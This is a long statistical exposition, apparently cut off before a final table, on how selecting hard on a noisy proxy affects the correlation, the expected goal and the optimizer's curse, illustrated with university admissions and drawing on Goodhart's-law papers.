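Suppose the office later observes how the admitted applicants performed and wants to know whether their test scores still predicted performance. Even if they didn't, chance would make the correlation in a finite group somewhat above or below zero. When the true correlation is small, the calculated value varies from group to group with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, where n is the number of applicants. In a group of 100, this is about 0.1, so a correlation of 0.1 is no larger than the typical chance variation.

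Cohen's *A Power Primer* (1992) shows that a researcher needs 783 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.1, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the true correlation is zero. The number rises to 1,163 if the accepted risk is 1% and falls to 617 if it is 10%. *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, from the MRC CBU, a Cambridge research unit, quotes Dunlap and Myers's rule that 8/r² cases give at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r. For r = 0.1 this is 800, close to Cohen's 783.

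The test for zero correlation remains valid even though the selected scores are not normally distributed. It is equivalent to testing whether the slope in a regression of G on M is zero. That test requires only that the remainder R be normal with the same variance at every score, and selecting on M preserves both properties.

All n cases must come from above the cut-off, so the original population must contain n/α cases. With the mediocre proxy, the correlation falls to 0.1 at z = 5.23, when the office keeps about 1 in 12 million applicants. To get 783 cases above that cut-off, it would need about 9.4 billion applicants, more than the number of people alive. With the very good proxy, it would need about 10⁹⁵ applicants.

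At less extreme fractions the test is feasible, but the required population still grows quickly. The next table applies the 8/r² rule to the mediocre proxy.

| Selected fraction α | Exact ρ_α | Selected cases needed | Original population needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 150 | 1,500 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 260 | 26,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 360 | 360,000 |
| one in a million | 0.11 | 680 | 680 million |

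From the first row to the last, the number of selected cases needed rises less than fivefold, because the correlation falls slowly. The population needed rises more than 400,000-fold, almost entirely because selected cases become rare.

With 100,000 applicants and 1,000 places, the office has enough data to detect the mediocre test's remaining correlation of 0.18. If it admitted only 100 applicants, the true correlation would be 0.15, but the office would have only about a 31% chance of detecting it. In most years it would find no statistically significant relationship between scores and performance, and it could easily conclude that the test no longer predicted performance among the top scorers.

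Researchers do draw conclusions of this kind. Cohen describes a review by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer of 54 articles in a psychology journal. In seven of the studies, the researchers hypothesized that there was no effect and treated a non-significant result as confirmation. Half of these tests had at most a 25% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. A medium-sized correlation is 0.3, about twice the one the office is looking for.

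## What the selected cases gain in the true goal

In the Gaussian model, the average value of the true goal among the selected cases rises without limit as the cut-off rises, even though the proxy predicts less and less well which of them is best. As the office becomes more selective, it therefore admits better applicants on average, despite the falling correlation.

### The average goal above the cut-off

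Since G = βM + R and the remainder R has mean zero at every cut-off, the average goal among the selected cases is β times their average proxy. That average is σλ(z), with β = ρ² and σ = 1/ρ, so

E[G | M ≥ m] = ρ² · λ(z)/ρ = ρλ(z)

If the office selects on the goal itself, ρ = 1 and the gain is λ(z). Selecting on a proxy with correlation ρ therefore achieves a fraction ρ of the best possible gain, however selective the office is.

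| Selected fraction α | Selecting on G itself | Proxy with ρ = 0.9 | Proxy with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 2.40 | 1.33 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 3.03 | 1.68 |
| one in a million | 4.95 | 4.45 | 2.47 |

The entries are in standard deviations of the goal above the population mean. If the office could see G, it could admit the top 2.1% on G and get the same average quality as the top 1% on the very good test. To match the top 1% on the mediocre test, it could admit the top 22% on G. About 6% of the applicants admitted with the mediocre test are below the average of the whole pool, compared with fewer than one in a million of those admitted with the very good test.

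The average has no upper limit because λ(z) is the mean of values that all exceed z, so ρλ(z) is always larger than ρz. But each tenfold tightening of selection adds less. With the very good proxy, moving from the top 10% to the top 1% adds 0.82, while moving from one in a million to one in ten million adds only 0.39. A perfect proxy shows the same pattern (0.91 and 0.43), so noise doesn't cause the slowdown. It happens because extreme values of a normal variable are rare, and each further step requires many more candidates.

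Majka and El-Mhamdi prove the limiting version, in which the expected goal grows in proportion to m. When the noise is independent of the goal, the constant of proportionality is ρ². This agrees with the exact formula, because ρ²m equals ρz and λ(z)/z approaches 1 as z grows. Their lemma assumes that the goal varies more than the noise. The mediocre proxy violates this condition, but its expected goal still rises without limit, because a positive covariance between goal and proxy is enough for normal variables.

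### Regression to the mean

The selected cases have an average proxy of λ/ρ and an average goal of ρλ. The goal therefore accounts for a fraction ρ² of the proxy's average excess over its mean, and noise accounts for the remaining 1 − ρ². Among the top 1% on the very good test, the average proxy is 2.96, with 2.40 from the goal and 0.56 from noise. On the mediocre test, the average proxy is 5.33, with 1.33 from the goal and 4.00 from noise.

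These shares are the same at every cut-off, so harder selection does not shift the mix toward noise. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain why normal variables divide a high total between them. Among values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least five above it. An extreme value of either component is therefore very improbable, and the most likely way to reach a high total is a moderate amount of each. The exact division follows from the probability density of a pair (G, ξ), which falls as G² + ξ²/ε² rises. Among pairs that add up to m, this sum is smallest at G = m/(1 + ε²), which is ρ²m.

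Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If we measure both variables in standard deviations from their means, the expected goal is ρ times the proxy. In *Why the tails come apart*, Lewis gives the example of a person four standard deviations above the mean on some factor, whose expected outcome is only two standard deviations above the mean. This is correct for a correlation of 0.5, not for the R-square of 0.5 that he states. About one person in 32,000 is more than four standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 44 is more than two. The gap between the factor and the expected outcome grows in proportion to the factor.

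A second test would make the regression visible. Suppose the admitted applicants, who averaged 767 points, take another test that is equally noisy, with noise independent of the first. Their average would drop to 716 if the test is very good and to 567 if it is mediocre. Their ability is the same, but the office picked people who had, on average, good luck on the first test, and their luck on the second is average.

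Test scores also regress toward the mean when applicants are selected on G. If the office could identify the 1% of applicants with the highest G, it would find that they averaged 740 on the very good test and 633 on the mediocre one, both below the 767 that the top scorers averaged.

### The optimizer's curse

Each score is an unbiased measurement of the applicant who gets it, because the noise has mean zero whatever the value of G. The bias comes from choosing the highest scores and then taking them at face value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, studied this problem in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option is on average worth less than its estimate. They call the average shortfall the *expected disappointment*. In the present notation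 it is the mean of M − G among the selected cases, or

E[ξ | M ≥ m] = (1 − ρ²)λ(z)/ρ

This expression increases with the cut-off. For the very good proxy, it is 0.37 at the top 10%, 0.56 at the top 1% and 1.04 at the top one in a million. For the mediocre proxy, it is 2.63, 4.00 and 7.42 at the same cut-offs. The winner is thus overrated by a larger amount as the cut-off rises, though the proportion stays the same.

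The entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option disappoints by 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in value, because the best one then often has the highest estimate. *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives revised figures for three options at different spacings, after a reader found that the original simulation had understated the disappointment.

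| Spacing between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a spacing of 1, the original paper had given a disappointment of 0.22 instead of 0.54.

*The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal, simulates a charity evaluator whose options vary in the same way as the applicants here. The true effects of 30 programmes have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 50. In 10,000 runs, the evaluator typically overestimated the top-rated programme by about 50 lives, or roughly 25% of its true effect. The Gaussian model reproduces these figures. With ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.89, the overestimate is ε² of the true value, or exactly 25%. For the number of lives, we replace λ with 2.04, the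 mean of the largest of 30 standard normal values. The winner then has an average estimate of 228 lives and an average true effect of 183, a difference of 46 when calculated from the unrounded values.

With more programmes to choose from, both the true effect and the overestimate increase:

| Number of programmes | Average true effect of the winner | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 183 | 46 |
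| 1,000 | 290 | 72 |
| 1,000,000 | 435 | 109 |

When an evaluator searches a million programmes instead of 30, the chosen programme falls short of its estimate by more than twice as much, but it also saves more than twice as many lives.

The word "curse" can therefore mislead. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the error lies in the naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions will achieve, not in the decisions themselves. In the post's example of a decision tree, picking the option with the higher estimated payoff at each branch is the right thing to do, but averaging these winning estimates over the branches overstates the value of the whole tree. The post also notes the similarity to the winner's curse in auctions, where the company that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

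When all estimates are equally noisy, correcting them for the curse multiplies every excess by the same factor ρ² and leaves the ranking unchanged. The top-rated option therefore remains the best choice, even though it will probably fall short of its estimate. In titotal's simulation, it was actually the best of the 30 programmes in slightly more than half of the runs, and it was usually in the top three in the rest.

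### The tails come apart

The university would admit 542 of the 1,000 best applicants in its pool of 100,000 if it used the very good test, and 129 if it used the mediocre one.

G and the standardised proxy Z are both standard normal, so the top α of cases has the same cut-off, z, on each. The probability that a case in the top α by the proxy is also in the top α by the goal is therefore P(G ≥ z | Z ≥ z). Numerical integration gives the following values.

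| Selected fraction α | Overlap at ρ = 0.9 | Overlap at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 32% |
| 1% | 54% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 5% |
| one in a million | 26% | 0.4% |

The statistician Masaaki Sibuya proved in 1960 that this probability tends to zero for any correlation below 1. This property, called *asymptotic independence*, is the exact form of Lewis's observation that the most extreme cases on one variable are usually not the most extreme on another variable correlated with it.

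Splitting the goal into a part predicted by the proxy and a remainder R shows why this happens. A case with a proxy just above the cut-off z has an expected goal of ρz, so it is also in the top α by the goal only if R is at least about (1 − ρ)z. This gap widens as the cut-off rises, but the standard deviation of R stays at √(1 − ρ²). With the mediocre proxy, that standard deviation is 0.87, while the gap is 1.16 at the cut-off for the top 1% and 2.38 at the cut-off for the top one in a million.

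The top performers that selection misses have less extreme proxy values. Lewis attributes this to the larger number of people at less extreme levels. He estimates that if 10 people are four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, around 500 are three above it. Those 500 start at a disadvantage in any outcome that also depends on other traits, but among so many people a few will be exceptional in those traits too and will overtake all 10.

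The speed of the decline depends on ρ. We can find it by comparing two probabilities:

1. Z alone exceeds z with a probability that shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2).
2. The likeliest way for both G and Z to exceed z is for both to be close to z, where their joint density is proportional to e^(−z²/(1+ρ)).
3. Dividing the second by the first leaves e^(−(z²/2)(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)). Since α itself behaves roughly like e^(−z²/2), the overlap shrinks roughly like α^((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)).

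The exponent is 1/3 for the mediocre proxy and 1/19 for the very good one. As α approaches zero, each tenfold reduction in α cuts the mediocre proxy's overlap by a little more than half but the very good proxy's by only about 11%. The power of α is a poor estimate of the overlap because it leaves out factors that change more slowly. At one in a million and ρ = 0.9, it gives 48%, while the exact overlap is 26%. For the same ρ, the exact overlap falls to 10% at a selected fraction of about one in a trillion.

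"Independence" is a slightly misleading name for this property. If G and M were independent, the overlap would be α. But an applicant in the top 1% on the mediocre test is 13 times as likely as a random applicant to be in the top 1% by G, and for the top one in a million the factor is about 4,500. As the cutoff gets stricter, the proxy improves the chance of finding a top case by a larger factor, but top cases become rare even faster.

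### What a vanishing correlation means

Researchers disagree about whether a correlation that falls to zero shows that a proxy has failed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's criterion is that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" if its correlation with the goal among the top cases becomes zero or negative. They call a near-zero correlation weak Goodhart and a negative one strong Goodhart. In the weak form, they say, over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal.

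In the Gaussian model, one of these two descriptions of the weak form holds and the other does not. The correlation goes to zero, but over-optimising the measure is not useless, because the expected goal keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plot for normal noise shows this steady rise. Both descriptions hold in another case they study, where the goal has an upper limit and the noise is exponential. Above a certain cut-off, the correlation is exactly zero and further selection does not change the expected goal.

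In the Gaussian model, the regression slope of the goal on the proxy stays constant and positive even as selection pushes the correlation toward zero. If the correlation were exactly zero, the slope would also be zero, and a higher proxy would no longer predict a higher goal. Further selection raises the expected goal as long as the slope is positive, so the correlation is the wrong statistic for deciding whether to continue.

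An effect similar to range restriction also appears in financial data. In *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, Longin and Solnik (2000) warn that studies of whether stock markets become more correlated in volatile times have often reported misleading results, because correlation and volatility have a spurious relationship.

Majka and El-Mhamdi respond to the difficulty by adding the expected goal to the classification.

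| Outcome | Correlation among the selected | Expected goal as the cut-off rises |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | approaches its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | approaches its maximum |
| Weak | no condition | stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | no condition | falls to its minimum |

A normally distributed goal has no finite maximum, so "approaches its maximum" means the goal's expected value goes to infinity. The Gaussian case is therefore classed as benign.

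Their formal definitions of "no Goodhart" and "benign" overlap. "No Goodhart" requires only that the correlation be positive at every cut-off above some point. The Gaussian correlation is positive at every cut-off, so the model satisfies both definitions. They describe "no Goodhart" informally as the case in which the proxy stays informative. Requiring the correlation to stay above some fixed positive level would express this and separate the two classes.

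The labels also changed meaning between the two papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong Goodhart" for cases where heavy-tailed noise makes the correlation negative and the expected goal falls back to the population average. Under the 2025 definitions, the same outcome is weak Goodhart, because the average lies between the minimum and the maximum.

Thomas and Kwa judge a proxy by the expected goal alone. They point out that under joint normality, each additional unit of the proxy raises the expected goal by the same amount, so the proxy is "inefficient, but it's not doomed". They conclude that one can go "full speed ahead" if the error is independent and light-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the goal and the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, the expected goal goes to infinity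 as the cut-off does, for every goal that has a finite mean and no upper bound.

For the admissions example, the table gives the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen admitted applicants will do better in the degree.

| Two applicants drawn from | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| the whole pool | 86% | 67% |
| the top 1% by score | 66% | 55% |

For the mediocre test, this chance is not much above 50%, and it approaches 50% for any imperfect proxy as the cut-off rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's concern about the correlation is justified if the scores are used to rank the admitted applicants against one another.

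Now suppose the university wants to give scholarships to 100 of the 1,000 admitted applicants.

| How the university picks the 100 | Average G at ρ = 0.9 | Average G at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 2.40 | 1.33 |
| by test score | 3.03 | 1.68 |
| by G itself, if it could | about 3.4 | about 2.9 |

Awarding the scholarships by score is the same as selecting the top 0.1% of the whole pool. On the very good test, this achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement over a random draw, although the correlation among the admitted is only 0.54. On the mediocre test, it achieves a bit less than a quarter. These shares are larger than the correlations because most scores above a cut-off are only slightly above it, but a few are far above, and the scholarships go to those few. Discarding the scores because of their low correlation would lose this improvement.

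For some purposes, though, "benign" understates the loss. The shortfall compared with selecting on the goal itself is (1 − ρ)λ(z), which also grows without limit. For the mediocre proxy, it rises from 1.33 at the top 1% to 2.47 at one in a million. A funder who needs a few good projects can accept this shortfall, but one who wants the single best project in a very large field will probably miss it, however well the proxy correlates with quality across the whole field.

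The advice to select as hard as possible on the proxy depends on the model's assumptions holding in the far tail, where there is little data to check them. Thomas and Kwa warn that a normal model can be very misleading because most real quantities have heavier tails, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the error and the goal don't seem to be independent in practice.

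## How goal and noise come to offset each other among the selected

Goal and noise are independent in the whole applicant pool, but selecting on their sum makes them negatively correlated. Among the applicants a university admits, the more able had less luck on the test, on average, than the less able. As the cut-off rises, the correlation between ability and luck approaches −1, and differences in one almost cancel differences in the other.

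### A sum that hardly varies

The split of the goal into a predicted part and a remainder, G = βM + R, also gives a split of the noise. Since ξ = M − G,

ξ = (1 − β)M − R

The remainder R enters the goal with a plus sign and the noise with a minus sign, so an applicant who is better than the score predicts must have had worse luck than it predicts, by the same amount.

The covariance of G and ξ therefore has two parts. Their shared dependence on M contributes β(1 − β)Var(M), which is ε²/(1 + ε²) before selection, and the remainder contributes −Var(R), which is −ε²/(1 + ε²). In the whole pool the two parts cancel. Selection multiplies the first by v, the share of the proxy's variance that remains, and leaves the second alone:

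Cov(G, ξ | M ≥ m) = −(1 − v) · ε²/(1 + ε²)

As the cut-off rises, v goes to zero and the covariance tends to −ε²/(1 + ε²). This limit is −0.19 for the very good proxy (ρ = 0.9) and −0.75 for the mediocre one (ρ = 0.5). El-Mhamdi and Hoang obtain the same limit from their integrals in Lemma 10.

The variances of G and ξ among the selected cases both tend to ε²/(1 + ε²) too, so the correlation between them tends to −1. At any cut-off it is

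Corr(G, ξ | M ≥ m) = −ε(1 − v) / √((ε² + v)(1 + ε²v))

| Selected fraction α | Goal–noise correlation at ρ = 0.9 | Goal–noise correlation at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.38 | −0.42 |
| 10% | −0.62 | −0.66 |
| 1% | −0.75 | −0.78 |
| 0.1% | −0.81 | −0.84 |
| one in a million | −0.90 | −0.91 |

The two columns are close even though one proxy is much noisier. Goal and noise are interchangeable in the sum, so replacing ε with 1/ε does not change the formula. At a given selected fraction, the correlation is most negative when goal and noise vary equally (ε = 1).

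The goal and the noise offset each other because most of the selected cases are just above the cut-off, where G + ξ is almost constant. If every admitted applicant had the same score m, ξ would equal m − G and its correlation with G would be −1. Among the top 1% on the mediocre test, the goal has a standard deviation of 0.88 and the noise 0.98. If they were still independent, their sum would have a standard deviation of 1.32, but the actual figure is 0.62, which is lower than for either part alone.

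Goal and noise offset each other because a less promising applicant needs more luck to get in. On the mediocre test, with its cut-off of 4.65, admitted applicants of average promise (G = 0) had average noise of 5.18, while those with G = 2 had average noise of 3.40. The applicants with G = 2 are two units better, but their average score is only 0.22 higher.

The offset also explains the weak correlation between score and goal. The covariance of G with M is the variance of G plus the covariance of G with ξ. For the top 1% on the mediocre test, this sum is 0.774 − 0.677 = 0.097. It stays positive at every cut-off but shrinks toward zero as the cut-off rises.

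### Berkson's paradox

Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 for hospital patients. A patient without diabetes must have entered hospital for some other reason, so that patient is more likely than a member of the general public to have an inflamed gallbladder. The two diseases can therefore appear negatively associated in hospital records even if they are unrelated in the general population.

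Suppose we roll two dice, with the first as the goal and the second as the noise. If we keep only rolls that total at least 10, six of the 36 equally likely rolls remain: 4–6, 5–5, 5–6, 6–4, 6–5 and 6–6.

- If the first die shows 4, the second must show 6.
- If the first shows 5, the second shows 5 or 6, with an average of 5.5.
- If the first shows 6, the second shows 4, 5 or 6, with an average of 5.

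Each die has variance 5/9 among these six rolls, and their covariance is −5/18, so the correlation is −1/2. This correlation arises because the cut-off removed the rolls in which both dice were low or middling, not because the dice influence each other. Each die also averages 5.33 instead of the usual 3.5, just as the admitted applicants have both more ability and more luck than the pool.

The same thing happens whenever someone selects on a combination of two qualities. McElreath, in a textbook chapter on the hazards of regression, argues that scientific studies will show a negative association between newsworthiness and trustworthiness as long as grant and journal reviewers care about both.

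Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, studied the problem in personnel selection, where an employer often adds up two test scores. They simulated 1,000 applicants and kept the half with the highest totals. When the two scores were uncorrelated among all applicants, their correlation among those kept was −0.47. The formula above gives the same value for ε = 1.

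They also simulated two tests with a correlation of 0.50 and compared several ways of keeping half of the applicants.

| Rule for keeping half of the applicants | Correlation of A and B among those kept |
|---|---|
| highest scores on A alone | 0.33 |
| cut on A, then on B among those left | 0.35 |
| highest totals A + B | 0.05 |
| highest totals 3A + B | 0.13 |
| highest totals 10A + B | 0.25 |

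Selecting on a total lets a high score on one test make up for a low score on the other, while separate cut-offs do not. The distortion is greatest when both tests have equal weight. A stricter cut-off on A + B would turn the correlation between the tests negative. Calculated exactly, the correlation is zero when the employer keeps about the top 44% and −0.55 among the top 1%.

Sackett and colleagues give a real example from admission to medical and dental schools in Belgium, where about 30% of candidates passed a set of tests. Among 1,787 students who passed and enrolled, scores on a science test and a cognitive ability test had a correlation of only 0.13. Admission depended on a total score that included both tests. Correcting for selection on this total raised the estimated correlation to 0.46. The usual correction, which assumes selection on one of the tests alone, would have given 0.16.

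Data on the selected cases alone therefore can't directly show whether the noise was independent of the goal. Suppose a university finds that its students who perform better had been less lucky on the entrance test. It should expect this pattern even if luck and ability were unrelated among the applicants. To learn about the applicants, it has to correct for selection on the score.

### Goal and noise that are correlated from the start

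The noise may also depend on the goal before any selection. Their covariance is negative if weaker applicants prepare harder for the test, and positive if abler applicants went to schools that teach test technique. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow for this by making G and ξ jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. The independent case has a = 1, b = ε² and c = 0. The covariance must lie between −√(ab) and √(ab) because a correlation must lie between −1 and 1.

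Their Lemma 3.1 gives the expected goal at high cut-offs:

E[G | M > m] ~ (a + c)m / (a + b + 2c)

Their Theorem 3.1 gives the correlation:

Corr(G, M | M > m) ~ (a + c)√(a + b + 2c) / (m√(ab − c²))

They prove both by approximating integrals over the region above the cut-off, but both also follow from the exact formulas for jointly normal variables.

1. The proxy has variance a + b + 2c, and its covariance with the goal is a + c. The regression slope is therefore β = (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), and the initial correlation is ρ = (a + c)/√(a(a + b + 2c)).
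2. The average goal above the cut-off is β times the average proxy. At high cut-offs the average proxy is close to m, which gives Lemma 3.1.
3. When v is small, the exact correlation after selection is close to √v · ρ/√(1 − ρ²). Inserting the new ρ turns ρ/√(1 − ρ²) into (a + c)/√(ab − c²).
4. At high cut-offs √v is close to 1/z, which is √(a + b + 2c)/m. Multiplying the two expressions gives Theorem 3.1.

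As selection gets harder, the covariance between goal and noise among the selected tends to (c² − ab)/(a + b + 2c), which is minus the variance of the remainder. This limit is negative whatever the initial covariance c, so even a goal and noise that start out positively correlated end up offsetting each other if selection is hard enough.

### When selection lowers the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi state Lemma 3.1 for a goal that varies more than the noise (a > b), although the version in their appendix omits this condition. If a > b, then √(ab) is smaller than a. Since c cannot be lower than −√(ab), the covariance of goal and proxy, a + c, is positive. The expected goal rises without limit whenever a + c is positive, even if a is not greater than b, as with the mediocre proxy, where b is 3.

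If a + c is zero, the goal and proxy are independent and selection has no effect on the goal. If a + c is negative, the expected goal falls without limit as the cut-off rises. An applicant with goal G has expected noise cG/a and therefore an expected score of (a + c)G/a, so when a + c is negative, abler applicants score lower on average.

When a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each additional unit of the goal comes with 1.5 units less noise on average, so the expected score drops by half a unit. The correlation between goal and score is −0.35 before selection and −0.12 among the top 1% by score, whose average goal is −0.94. As the cut-off rises, the correlation tends to zero from below, so Theorem 3.1 still holds, but the expected goal falls to its minimum, which is strong Goodhart under the 2025 definitions.

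This is a poor model of Goodhart's law, though, because the proxy was never a good measure of the goal. Their correlation is already negative in the whole population, and a large enough unselected sample would show it. With jointly normal variables, selection never turns a positive correlation negative.

### Fixed cut-off or fixed fraction

According to a summary table in Majka and El-Mhamdi, a negative covariance c increases the expected goal and lowers the correlation, while a positive c does the reverse. Their comparison holds the cut-off m fixed. The result is different if the selected fraction is fixed instead, as it is for an office with a fixed number of places.

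The next table compares a fixed cut-off of m = 3 with a fixed selected fraction of 1%, for a goal with variance a = 1 and noise with variance b = 0.25.

| Covariance c | Initial ρ | Fraction above m = 3 | Average G above m = 3 | ρ_α above m = 3 | Average G in top 1% | ρ_α in top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 0.89 | 0.0004% | 4.18 | 0.37 | 2.38 | 0.53 |
| −0.25 | 0.87 | 0.03% | 3.22 | 0.38 | 2.31 | 0.47 |
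| 0 | 0.89 | 0.36% | 2.67 | 0.50 | 2.38 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.2% | 2.47 | 0.67 | 2.52 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.8% | 2.40 | 0.84 | 2.61 | 0.82 |

In their table, the average goal falls and the correlation rises as c increases at the fixed cut-off. But the office selects more strictly when c is lower, because a negative covariance makes the proxy vary less and fewer applicants reach a score of 3. About one in 258,000 applicants reaches it at c = −0.40, compared with one in 55 at c = 0.40. Much of the higher average goal at low c is due to this stricter selection.

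When the selected fraction is fixed, z, λ and v are the same in every row. The average goal is √a · ρλ, and the correlation after selection is a function of ρ and v, so for a given goal both depend on c only through ρ, and they rise and fall together. The last two columns are lowest at c = −0.25 and increase as c moves away from that value in either direction.

The rows for c = −0.40 and c = 0 are identical in these columns because they describe the same proxy in different units. Dividing the first proxy by 0.6 gives it variance 1.25 and noise independent of the goal, like the second. A score of 3 on the first is therefore equivalent to a score of 5 on the second. The same rescaling, dividing M by (a + c)/a, removes the covariance from any jointly normal model in which a + c is positive. A comparison at a fixed m therefore depends partly on the proxy's units.

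ρ is lowest when c = −b. Since G = M − ξ, once we know the score, we are exactly as uncertain about the goal as about the noise. This uncertainty is greatest when the score gives no information about the noise, which happens when their covariance, b + c, is zero. When b + c is positive, raising c makes the noise more predictable from the score and increases ρ; when it is negative, raising c does the opposite.

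The sign of b + c also determines whether selected cases are, on average, worse or better than their scores indicate. Their expected noise is proportional to b + c, which is negative at c = −0.40, so the selected applicants are on average better than their scores. This reverses the optimizer's curse for this proxy, although dividing the scores by 0.6 would restore the curse without changing who gets in.

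Even at a fixed cut-off, the goal and the correlation move in opposite directions only in some cases. The slope in Lemma 3.1 decreases with c only if a > b. For the mediocre proxy (a = 1, b = 3), raising c from 0 to 1 increases both the slope, from 0.25 to 0.33, and the correlation. When a > b, making c more negative eventually raises the correlation again, because goal and noise become almost perfectly dependent.

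### Almost perfect dependence

As c approaches √(ab) or −√(ab), the noise and the proxy both become nearly exact multiples of the goal, and the variance of the remainder, (ab − c²)/(a + b + 2c), goes to zero. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the proxy approaches 1.5G at the upper limit and 0.5G at the lower one, either of which would rank the applicants in exact order of G.

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that for any selected fraction, however small, choosing the right covariance can bring the correlation within that fraction as close to 1 as desired. At c = 0.499, the correlation is 0.998 in the top 1% and 0.994 in the top one in a million. At c = −0.499, the values are 0.98 and 0.95.

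This does not contradict Theorem 3.1, which fixes c and then raises the cut-off. For any c short of the limit, some remainder is left, and the correlation goes to zero as the cut-off rises. The theorem's approximation is less accurate for better proxies. At c = 0.499, it exceeds 1 until the cut-off is more than 47 standard deviations above the mean.

If the noise varies more than the goal, the proxy becomes negatively correlated with the goal as c nears its lower limit. With a = 1 and b = 3, the proxy approaches −0.73G as c approaches −√3. The correlation then tends to −1, and the test ranks the applicants in almost exactly the reverse order.

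## What changes when the noise is not Gaussian or depends on the goal

In the Gaussian model, the correlation falls because the spread of M above the cut-off shrinks, while the slope of the goal on the proxy stays the same. When extreme noise is more common than in a normal distribution, the spread may instead stay constant, as with an exponential tail, or grow, as with a power law. The slope then changes too. It can fall to zero or turn negative, and the average goal can level off or fall back to its value before selection.

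### How far the noise overshoots

A case with goal g reaches the cut-off m only if its noise is at least m − g. The overshoot is the amount by which the noise exceeds this minimum, so selected cases with goal g have an average proxy of m plus their average overshoot. Cases with a higher goal need less noise to reach the cut-off. If noise and goal are independent, the sign of the correlation after selection therefore depends on how the average overshoot changes with the noise required.

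When the noise is normal, applicants who need more of it to reach the cutoff exceed the cutoff by less on average. Among the top 1% on the mediocre test, applicants with G = 0 exceed it by an average of 0.53 and those with G = 2 by 0.75, which keeps the correlation positive.

The tail of the noise also determines how much a better case gains from a stricter cut-off. On the same test, where the noise is Gaussian, an applicant with G = 2 is 17 times as likely as one with G = 0 to reach the cut-off for the top 1%, and 44 times as likely to reach the one for the top 0.1%. This growing advantage is why the average goal keeps rising.

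| Tail of the noise | Average overshoot beyond x | Advantage of a better case as the cut-off rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | about ε²/x, shrinks | grows without limit |
| Exponential with mean s | s, constant | stays constant |
| Power law with density proportional to x⁻ᵏ | x/(k − 2), grows | disappears |

A power-law tail is *heavy*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. Normal and exponential tails are *light*.

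### Exponential noise

El-Mhamdi and Hoang begin with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exponential noise. When the cut-off is at least 1, every case needs noise to reach it. Exponential noise is memoryless, so the amount by which selected cases exceed the cut-off has the same distribution whatever their goal value. The correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases is therefore exactly zero, which is their Theorem 1.

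The average goal stops changing at the same point. A case with goal g reaches the cut-off with probability e^(−(m − g)/s), so the selected cases have a density proportional to e^(g/s). The cut-off m only affects how many cases get through. Their average goal is

1/(1 − e^(−1/s)) − s

at every cut-off from 1 upwards.

The constants printed in Theorem 1 need correcting because El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the goal as having variance 1, while a uniform variable on this interval has variance 1/12. The noise must therefore have s = ε/√12, not ε√12. For the very good proxy (ρ = 0.9), the corrected plateau begins at the top 14%, with an average goal of 0.86, whereas the printed constants would put it at the top 75%, with an average of 0.55. For the mediocre proxy (ρ = 0.5), the corrected plateau begins at the top 43%, with an average of 0.66. Both corrected averages are above the unselected population's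 0.5 but below the maximum of 1, so this is weak Goodhart under the 2025 definitions.

The average goal can plateau even when the goal has no upper limit. If the goal is normal with variance 1 and the noise is exponential, the same weighting by e^(g/s) moves the average goal toward a limit of 1/ε. For the very good proxy, this limit is 2.06. With normal noise, the top 1% already average 2.40.

### Power-law noise

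El-Mhamdi and Hoang next keep the uniform goal but give the noise a power-law tail. The noise is at least η (eta) and exceeds any larger value x with probability (η/x)^(k−1), where k is the exponent they write as β. They require k > 3 so that the variance is finite.

The average overshoot is now proportional to the noise required. Once m is at least 1 + η, selected cases with goal g have an average proxy of

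m + (m − g)/(k − 2)

When the noise follows a power law, cases with a lower goal value g need more noise to pass the cut-off, and noise that passes a higher level tends to exceed it by more. Among the selected cases, those with lower g therefore tend to score further above the cut-off. The cases with the very highest scores are worse, on average, than those just above the cut-off, so the correlation between proxy and goal is negative among the selected cases.

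The next table compares the two kinds of noise for a uniform goal and an initial correlation of 0.9, with k = 5 for the power law.

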